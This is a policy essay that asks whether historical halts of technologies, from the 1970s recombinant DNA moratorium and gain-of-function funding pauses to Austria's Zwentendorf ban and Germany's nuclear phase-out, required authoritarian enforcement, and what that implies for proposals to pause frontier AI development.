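# Did past technology pauses require authoritarian enforcement, and what it means for AI

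## The claim that halting a technology needs authoritarian rule

People have sometimes held back technologies they could have built or used. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, until they had agreed how to do them safely. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Many countries ban human cloning.

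In 2023 thousands of scientists, executives and public figures signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. Later campaigners have asked for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A common objection is that only a police state or a world government could enforce such a halt. If that is right, anyone deciding whether to halt AI also has to consider the dangers of such a government.

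The dispute mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies train and run these models with compute, processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Pause For Thought* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarises an online debate from that year. The participants agreed at least roughly on what an effective pause would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than, say, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and would monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban.

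Restraint is any decision not to develop or use a technology that someone could have pursued, whether or not a law requires it. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt intended to end on a set date or once some condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. The difference matters because the argument that a halt requires a police state is much stronger for a halt of fifty years than for one of six months. But a moratorium can become a ban in effect if its condition is never met. Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters, argued that this could happen if companies had to prove a new model safe first, since the proof could take decades or longer.

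### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest account of a technology that only mass surveillance could contain, and it predates the debate about pausing AI. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

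Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If the American government had learned of it in the 1930s and tried to suppress the idea, it would have had to close the physics departments, and it could not have explained why without giving the secret away. Expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. After a few cities were destroyed, the government would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario and contrasts it with one in which law and order collapse.

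He hypothesises from such cases that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

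Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would need extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to do the policing, in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies the wearer's activity, and officers review anything suspicious. They can then send a drone or a police unit.

That image of neck tags often turns up in arguments about AI. Bostrom proposes surveillance of everyone as the remedy for a weapon that almost anyone can make. Where the danger comes from a few powerful states with reasons to act recklessly, he proposes global governance and doubts that domestic surveillance would help much. His paper treats a race to build superintelligence as this second kind of danger, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to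 someone less careful. By his classification, then, an AI race among a few big developers calls for agreements and inspectors, and neck tags would be needed only if small groups could build the dangerous systems too.

Bostrom also did not set out to show that halting a given technology takes a police state. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and asks what would protect civilisation against *any* black ball, including one that nobody foresees. For a known danger, he suggests much narrower measures. For instance, a small number of closely monitored firms could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that not every laboratory owned a synthesis machine. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where states solved a global problem.

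### An indefinite pause on AI

Barnett supplied the missing step in the argument by moving from a race among a few actors to a danger that could come from almost anyone. He argued against an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose one.

Barnett first argues that a country that broke the pause and built AI able to do most human work could become immensely rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compares this incentive with the one that sustains tax havens. Most governments would gain from a common minimum tax on capital and have repeatedly tried to get one, but havens survive because a small country profits from being one. If governments cannot stop countries from becoming tax havens, he doubts that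 they can stop them from building AI, which would be far more profitable. He thinks enforcing a pause might require conquering countries that refused to join.

The rest of his case is about cost. He infers from an estimate of the brain's computing power that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose an international ban on making computer hardware raised its price by 1,000 percent, or elevenfold. If hardware kept improving despite the ban, about three and a half halvings would cancel that rise, which would take seven to ten years at the historical rate. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, would cut the cost further. Much of that progress comes from small experiments that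 researchers publish, so stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech.

Barnett concludes that plausibly nothing short of a global police state could sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades. He calls this conclusion uncertain, says he is not accusing pause advocates of wanting a police state, and leaves open whether a brief pause would be a good idea. His reasoning is weakest where it relies on the word "eventually". The brain shows that cheap intelligence is physically possible, but not when anyone will know how to train a machine to match it for $1 million, and how long lighter enforcement could last depends on that date.

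Nora Belrose (2023) raises two objections to a global pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, either of which would be enough for her case. She thinks it unlikely that anyone could establish a pause that did what its advocates want. If someone did, she thinks the means of enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level.

Most of her essay is about a pause that people could evade. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries that had not joined, and the least cautious researchers would move to those countries or work for them remotely. Chips would keep improving. If performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computing power after ten years, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Meanwhile, safety researchers could test their ideas only on old models.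 Cheaper and smaller hardware would also make the rule harder to enforce each year. She writes only a few lines about tyranny and refers readers to Barnett and another debater. Her essay therefore supports the claim that people would evade a loose pause much better than the claim that a strict one would turn into tyranny.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) raises two compatible worries about an international prohibition. Tight enforcement carries some risk of drift towards a global totalitarian system, but without it development continues in the least cooperative states, or in secret programmes run by governments that signed.

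The whole argument, in its strongest form, runs like this:

1. Advanced AI would bring enormous wealth and power to whoever had it.
2. With so much to gain, some state, company or group will always break or refuse an agreement not to build it.
3. The means of building it will become cheap and common, so that the possible defectors grow from a few large companies to almost anyone with a computer.
4. One successful defector is enough to undo the halt.
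5. A lasting halt therefore requires someone to watch everyone, everywhere, and to overrule any state that refuses to help.

The conclusion does follow if the premises hold. Are they true?

One objection to a halt is that someone will always defect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Shortly after a public statement called for a moratorium on superintelligence, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. His announcement is good evidence that a unilateral American halt would not stop Alibaba, but weak evidence about a mutual halt, because Wu had no agreement to break.

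The same paper models the choice between racing and stopping, with payoffs that depend on factors including each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. It finds that a moratorium can be compatible with a state's self-interest, although the room for one looks limited at present. Much depends on what leaders believe. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich has a strong reason to cheat, while one that expects it to kill everybody, including its own citizens, has very little. Part of the disagreement about enforcement is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

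Even governments that believe in the danger would still face the problem of enforcing a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the view that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. That threat gives most governments a reason to join, but it also makes even one defector intolerable. The paper therefore calls for global enforcement, restrictions on research and a halt lasting decades, and acknowledges that parts of the proposal might seem extreme. Advocates and critics of a long halt agree that voluntary promises would not be enough.

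Whether one defector defeats a halt depends on what the halt is for. David Manheim, who argued in the 2023 debate for a regulator of frontier models, replied under Belrose's essay that critics had made the same argument against nuclear non-proliferation, and that states had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a *1984*-style world government. Belrose would answer that the temptation to defect is greater with AI because it is far more useful than any weapon. The temptation probably is greater, but Manheim's example shows that a halt with some defectors can still be worth having, at least when each new defector adds only part of the danger.

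Alexander calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", because failed global treaties either go unsigned or don't work. He thinks voters who dislike AI may support a ban but will drop it once it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers. This prediction is sensible and gives some comfort to anyone afraid that a pause would produce a dictatorship, but it does not refute Barnett's argument that a long halt would *require* a police state. If the public refuses the police state, then on his account the halt fails. Barnett himself noted that readers could take his argument as a warning about either the feasibility of a halt or the harm it would do.

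### Coercion and authoritarian rule

Some critics call much milder measures "totalitarian". A 2023 essay from the newsletter From the New World, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, applies the word to a proposal for government oversight of companies that develop frontier AI. But the essay grants that the proposal leaves ordinary users alone, and that it would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts". A plan that they can stop does not fit the usual meaning of totalitarianism. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this usage in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He points out that what such critics call a global surveillance state is already policy in many sectors, and he counts American export controls on AI chips as an ordinary example.

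All law ultimately relies on coercion, so calling enforcement authoritarian should mean more than that it is coercive. Enforcement is authoritarian when it combines wide reach, severe penalties and little accountability. Reach is how many people or organisations the enforcers watch, search or can punish. Severity is how harsh the penalties are, from lost funding to fines, prison and military force. Accountability is whether courts, legislatures, voters or treaty members can check the enforcers and reverse what they do.

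Drug licensing imposes a compulsory halt that almost nobody would call authoritarian. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it on the evidence of clinical trials. The agency's reach is fairly narrow, since it inspects manufacturers and trial sites but does not search patients' homes. A company that applies honestly usually faces nothing worse than a refusal, although selling an unapproved drug can lead to seizure, fines or prosecution. Companies can challenge the agency in court, and Congress can rewrite the law.

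A halt can be effective with only light enforcement and still be a very harmful policy. Alexander thinks the FDA's slow and expensive approvals have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He makes a related complaint about housing in California, where regulators have come close to banning new construction. They did this through planning rules under elected governments, though he suggests that people a century ago would have said only a "hypercompetent police state" could do it.

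The three measures also diverge in harder cases. An air strike on a foreign reactor is about as severe as enforcement gets, but it reaches only one site. The High-tech Panopticon reaches everyone, but in Bostrom's account officers warn people repeatedly before arresting them, and human overseers watch the officers. Whether it counts as authoritarian depends on whether citizens could ever vote to remove the surveillance tags, which is a separate worry about permanent concentrations of power. In his story about a bomb made from a battery, accountability is lost early because a government that cannot say what it is forbidding cannot defend the prohibition in open court. That kind of secrecy is a warning sign of authoritarian rule even where penalties are mild.

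### Three versions of the claim

People who say that halting a technology takes authoritarian rule may mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The general claim is that every halt needs authoritarian enforcement. Few writers defend it explicitly, but people assume it when they quickly dismiss a pause as something only a dictatorship could manage. One counterexample refutes it if it meets three conditions. First, someone must have had both the ability and a reason to go ahead, since stopping people from building what they do not want takes no enforcement. Second, the halt must have lasted about as long as its makers intended. Third, the enforcement should have been light by more than one of the three measures, because total surveillance and long prison terms would severely restrict liberty even if voters had approved them. Barnett's own essay contains likely candidates.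 It lists the halt to above-ground nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning among the moratoria that lasted longer than their makers planned, and no world government enforces either.

The narrower, strategic claim is that authoritarian enforcement is necessary when a technology promises large military or economic advantage. Biologists' temporary pause on gene-splicing experiments doesn't refute it. A counterexample would need states or companies that could have built something they badly wanted but held back, under enforcement that had limited reach, mild penalties, or real checks on the enforcers. Such cases are harder to interpret. In the 2023 debate, one participant cited nuclear weapons as proof that a pause could not work, because many countries had built them, while Manheim found the same history encouraging, because far more countries had not. Nine states have the weapons today,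 which is a considerable success if the aim was to slow their spread, though a failure if it was to have none.

A treaty's collapse also doesn't support the strategic claim on its own. It shows only that the enforcement was too weak or the agreement badly made, not whether harsher enforcement would have saved it. Support for the claim would be a pattern across cases in which halts of valuable technologies held where enforcement was wide and harsh, and broke down where it was light.

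Barnett claims that an indefinite halt to advanced AI would need authoritarian enforcement, whatever was true of earlier technologies. No historical case can refute this outright, because it is a forecast about a technology whose costs are falling. Historical cases can still help test its premises, for instance by showing how often states with a strong motive to defect have done so. The rest of the evidence has to come from AI itself. The claim would be much weaker if compute remained a chokepoint, a scarce input that few parties make or hold and through which others can control a technology. It would also be much weaker if verification, the checking that each party is doing what it promised, could stay confined to large data centres even as training became more efficient. It would be stronger if capable models became trainable on ordinary computers within a few years.

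The claim about AI also covers less than its critics and defenders often assume. Barnett's argument does not apply to either of two pauses described in Bostrom's 2026 paper. In the first, a company that is ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no enforcement regime, though it ends when a competitor catches up. In the second, the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a limited time, and inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle.

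Even on longer halts, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Alexander used a forecasting tool that in 2023 put the arrival of transformative AI at about 2040, and found that drastic limits on computing power could delay it to 2070 at the latest. He and Barnett both expect chip restrictions to stop working eventually. Barnett thinks governments would then have to choose between a police state and giving up the halt. Alexander expects them to give it up. In that case the AI claim would be true, but the world would still have had up to thirty more years to work on safety.

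## Stops agreed by scientists and conditions set by funders

The least coercive way to hold back a technology is for the people who could develop it to agree not to. Funders can then make the agreement a condition of their grants, and journals can refuse work that breaks it. None of this requires laws or laboratory searches. Biologists have tried this several times, and people still propose their 1970s halt to some recombinant DNA experiments as a model for other fields.

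### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to test whether *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists urged Berg to drop the experiment, and in early 1972 he did. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, attributes part of the problem to a lack of training, since many of the new gene splicers were biochemists, who knew little about how to avoid infecting themselves.

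Others soon had the technique working. At a scientific conference in June 1973, after a talk on new ways of building DNA, a participant said that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". Attendees asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

Berg and ten other scientists published their answer in July 1974 as an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that those strains did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For the much larger class of experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria,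 they asked only for careful thought, because they disagreed about the danger. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential risks from little experimental data.

The letter was not binding, and scientists who ignored it risked little more than their colleagues' anger. But institutions with more power soon backed it. Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder, essentially banned the listed experiments. A company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice with one shipment saying it supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for those experiments.

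The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Berg later wrote the same of academic and industrial laboratories, in a passage that Vermeer (2024) quotes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light, and Berg was not a neutral judge. The claim is still believable, because the field was small, its members talked to each other constantly, and an academic who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had trouble publishing it.

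About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the halt should end. Most were molecular biologists, many of them from abroad, and the organisers also let in four lawyers and 16 journalists. Some participants did not want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the temporary halt became a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists looked careless. A law professor explained that courts could hold scientists liable for accidents and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. No law required the scientists to limit their research, but they knew that governments might pass one if they didn't limit it themselves.

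They got past the disagreement by grading experiments by risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, advised that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched its estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as airlocks and filtered air, and biological ones, meaning bacteria bred to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments still had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

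NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter, and by Peterson's account many researchers had held off until then. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to the airlocks and showers used for the worst known pathogens (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. These rules were stricter than the Asilomar terms, partly because scientists had demanded it. When the drafting committee produced a looser version in 1975, Berg objected and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest.

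At first the guidelines bound only researchers funded by NIH, as Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies then imposed them on their own grantees. NIH had no legal power to regulate, so its penalty for violations was to withhold money. University committees did most of the checking. But NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so few academic laboratories could do without its money. Some researchers still broke the rules. In March 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had accidentally violated the guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that had only provisional approval.

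Private firms were free to ignore the guidelines, but most chose to comply. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any firm had broken them, but noted that NIH could not have punished one that did. Firms also had a commercial reason to comply. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve gene-spliced products only if their makers had followed the guidelines. In December 1978 the agency gave notice that it intended to propose regulations, but by 1981 it had still published no official policy on such products. A drug company that ignored the guidelines therefore risked being unable to sell its product later, and that risk may have been enough to make it comply.

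In 1977 Congress considered bills that went further, ranging from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but none reached a vote of either full chamber. Scientists lobbied against them, preferring to deal with NIH. A 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to tell the government what they were doing also did not pass.

### The Cambridge ordinance

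Local government closed some of the gap. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council appointed a review board with no research scientists and later extended the halt by three months. The halt mainly affected future work, such as the research planned for a new facility at Harvard. Local activists who wanted a much broader moratorium complained in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) that the halt did not stop the gene-splicing experiments already under way at both universities.

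In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to replace the halt with the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it, and added requirements such as testing laboratory workers for experimental bacteria. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiments. A violator could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Cambridge thus had wider authority over local laboratories than NIH, but it was also clearly accountable, since the councillors had debated the matter in public and could repeal the ordinance.

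Meanwhile, the national rules loosened as the evidence improved. Scientists at workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not appear. NIH revised the guidelines in 1978, and in January 1980 it relaxed containment for many experiments using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. They were still a condition of NIH grants in August 2026, half a century after the brief halt, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on a replacement covering all biological hazards.

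### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping them spread more easily or resist a vaccine. Some researchers do it to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

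In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new studies that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants or private money to stop voluntarily. NIH exempted some projects and lifted the pause in December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review of risks and benefits before it funded any experiment likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. As with recombinant DNA, the halt ended once officials had a procedure for deciding which experiments to allow.

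A broader oversight policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. A violator could lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, but the Daily Caller News Foundation noted that there were no criminal penalties.

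Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement policy came in July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. Affected researchers had no way to end the suspension themselves, because that depended on the government finishing the new policy.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. Projects that might fall into these categories must go to an independent review body. A scientist whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop at once and report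 it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can also lead to the five-year ban.

These rules go well beyond the 1976 guidelines. An official at each institution must certify, under penalty of law, that its applications are truthful, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. A university that receives even one federal life-science grant must also look for privately funded work of this kind on its premises and report it each year, so the government can learn about research it does not fund.

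The suspensions have so far affected a fairly small group of projects. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported 40 suspended projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements and the review body exists. NIH says the White House policy gives federal agencies 120 days to publish their requirements, a deadline that passed in mid-November, but the policy's opening section allows 180 days.

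Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. If she is right, the policy reaches much further than its list of prohibited outcomes suggests. It is also less accountable than Cambridge's halt was, because a president imposed it by order, without a vote. But another president could withdraw it just as quickly, and the main punishment is still losing access to public money.

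### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Research on single mirror molecules, some of which might make long-lasting drugs, could continue.

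Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. As in 1974, scientists warned about their own research, but this time they did so much earlier, when they thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

American funders now have to follow the recommendation, because the July 2026 policy bars agencies from supporting the creation of mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against the work and that scientists disagreed about a ban. The effort to prevent the creation of mirror organisms still depends mainly on scientists' restraint and funders' refusal to pay.

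That restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no army relies on them. Mirror life also fails the first condition for a counterexample to the claim that every halt needs authoritarian enforcement, which is that someone must have been able to go ahead. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. If the remaining steps become easy, restraint will be harder to maintain, because one well-equipped laboratory with its own money might be able to make them.

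### Private money, other countries and longer stops

A funder's conditions only work on organisations that need its money. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take new legislation. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt the rules. The policy's warning that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal money later won't deter a company that never intends to apply. The prohibition also mostly excludes purely computational work, such as designing a new pathogen in software.

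Private money matters even more for frontier AI. Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s took place mostly in universities and depended on grants from one agency, NIH. Large AI companies pay for their own research out of revenue and investment, so a public science funder has little funding to withdraw. Their voluntary safety commitments are not backed by anything like NIH's grant conditions.

Professional norms can cross borders, unlike grant conditions, but they may not bind foreign governments. Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined its consensus. In the same decade, their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make pathogens more dangerous. A broad scientific norm against editing the genes of future children did not stop a researcher in China from doing so in 2018. The new American policy forbids federal funding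 for life-science research in countries of concern, but those countries can still fund the research themselves.

Journals similarly have little power over those who don't need to publish. Rejection could badly hurt an academic, but a weapons laboratory would rather keep its results secret, and a company can sell a product without publishing how it was made. The 2026 policy also lets editors decide whether manuscripts on risky pathogen research need extra review.

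Vermeer thinks that scientists kept to the recombinant DNA moratorium on the understanding that it was temporary. Even so, while NIH was still drafting its guidelines, a colleague warned the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, that scientists were "close to mutiny". The halt was less than two years old and covered only part of their field, and the first rewards, such as bacteria that make human insulin, were beginning to look achievable.

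A sceptic can object that Asilomar only delayed research. Within a few years scientists were doing nearly all the experiments they had wanted to do, and genetic engineering became a large industry. On this view, the episode shows that scientists will wait until they agree on safety rules, but not whether they would give up a valuable technology.

The letter's signatories had asked for a delay until researchers had assessed the risks or learned how to contain them. They got some of both, including weakened bacteria that laboratories could use in place of ordinary strains, so the pause succeeded as a moratorium. It is also a counterexample to the general claim that technology pauses require authoritarian enforcement. The scientists had the technique and strong reasons to use it, they stopped for about as long as they had intended, and the worst that most of them faced was disapproval or a lost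 grant.

But the reply does not apply to longer halts. The early fears turned out to be exaggerated, so nobody learned whether biologists would have stopped for decades if the evidence had called for it. NIH asked its advisory committee how to do the research safely, but never whether it should go ahead. Anyone who cites Asilomar in favour of an indefinite halt to AI is relying on a case in which the scientists who stopped expected to resume soon and did so.

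## National laws, licences and votes

Unlike a funder, a legislature can forbid work that others pay for. Democracies have used statutes, licences, budget votes and a referendum to hold back nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops, human cloning and the editing of future children's genes. Most of these measures restricted a small number of companies, airlines or clinics.

Some of these laws banned technologies that were bad investments and that companies were about to abandon anyway. Those cases are not counterexamples to the claim that halts need authoritarian enforcement, because nobody had much reason to go ahead. Sceptics think most of the cases are like this, but they are wrong about some of them.

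### Austria's unused reactor

Austria built one nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, and never switched it on. According to *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a dossier by the Austrian parliament's staff (the Parlamentsdirektion), work began in 1972 and public doubts grew from the mid-1970s, because people had heard of accidents at other plants and nobody had decided where to put the waste. Parliament could not settle whether to start the plant, so the question went to a referendum on 5 November 1978, the year construction finished. On a turnout of 64 percent, 50.5 percent voted against starting it, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

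According to *after the referendum*, a history on NPP Zwentendorf's website, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied the result to his own political future. Some people may therefore have voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, and parliament followed the vote.

The law it passed that December, printed in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978), has two short paragraphs. The first forbids building a plant that generates electricity by nuclear fission, or starting one that already exists. The second makes the federal government responsible for carrying this out. The law has no penalty clause and hardly needed one, because a single company owned the only reactor and nobody can run a power station in secret. A second company, which had been preparing to build another reactor, withdrew its application and dissolved itself by the end of the year.

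Zwentendorf's owner went to court for compensation. Austria's Supreme Court doubted that one company should bear the whole cost of making everybody feel safer, and referred the law to the Constitutional Court, which upheld the ban in VfGH (1986). The federal government, the provinces and some municipalities ultimately owned the company, so the public was already paying. The plant cost a total of 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion).

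In 1984 the Austrian government found that starting the reactor would save money. Heindl, Köck and Resch (1985) cited this finding when they called for a second referendum in *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie*. They added that a parliamentary subcommittee had judged seven of eight safety problems solved. The eighth was the waste, and the Soviet Union had just offered to take the spent fuel. Heindl, Köck and Resch supported the plant, and its construction costs were already sunk, so their figures do not show that Austria should have built another. But the question in 1978 was whether to run a finished reactor, and the law stopped its owners, who wanted to run it.

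The ban was also harder to repeal than to pass. In December 1979 parliament unanimously resolved that repeal should require a two-thirds vote of its members, followed by another referendum. Opponents of the ban collected signatures for a petition, the Nationalrat's *Volksbegehren betreffend die Aufhebung des Atomsperrgesetzes vom 15. Dezember 1978* (1980), which parliament debated without repealing the ban. The 1985 motion did not lead to a second referendum either. The owners agreed to wind up the company in March 1985, a year before the Chernobyl accident turned Austrians firmly against nuclear power.

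In 1999 parliament repeated the ban in a constitutional law, the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999). A simple majority can therefore no longer remove the ban, even though it resulted from a vote won by one percentage point. This reduces accountability, but only mildly, because Austrians who want reactors can still campaign for them, and hardly any politicians did in 1999.

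### Germany's phase-out

Germany had much more to lose, because it got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power in early 2011 and private shareholders owned much of the industry. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), a 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce before closing. Companies could transfer these allowances to newer reactors, and the law set no final closing date. A new government raised the allowances in 2010, which would have kept the reactors running for another 12 years on average. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan a few months later, Parliament cancelled the increase and for the first time set a closing date for every reactor.

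Germany closed eight reactors at once and the other nine in stages. The last three were due to stop at the end of 2022 but ran until April 2023, because Russia had cut off most of its gas deliveries and the German government wanted the extra power for the winter. Four large energy companies ran nearly the whole industry. Running a nuclear plant without a licence is a crime in Germany, punishable by up to five years in prison, but no operator did so, and the companies sued while complying with the closures.

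The companies won in part. The judges accepted that parliament could respond to public fear after Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. But they found that the law violated property rights because two companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before their reactors had to close, and because companies that had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension received no compensation.

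The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until June 2018 to repair the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) found that parliament still had not done so. The dispute ended when the companies dropped all their legal actions in return for about €2.43 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. DW reported that €1.42 billion of this would go to Swedish state-owned Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE.

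Economics does not easily explain these closures. The companies had invested in their reactors after the 2010 extension, and they spent years in court over the electricity they could no longer sell. No German utility had started building a new reactor for decades, so the law's effect was to shut down plants that already worked. Coal-fired stations, whose smoke kills people, replaced some of the lost power.

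The phase-out is also some evidence against the strategic claim that only authoritarian means can halt a technology with large economic benefits. Germany gave up something valuable and had to enforce the phase-out against only a few companies, which sued the state and received compensation. But Germany could buy electricity abroad or generate it in other ways, and no rival gained a decisive lead by keeping its reactors.

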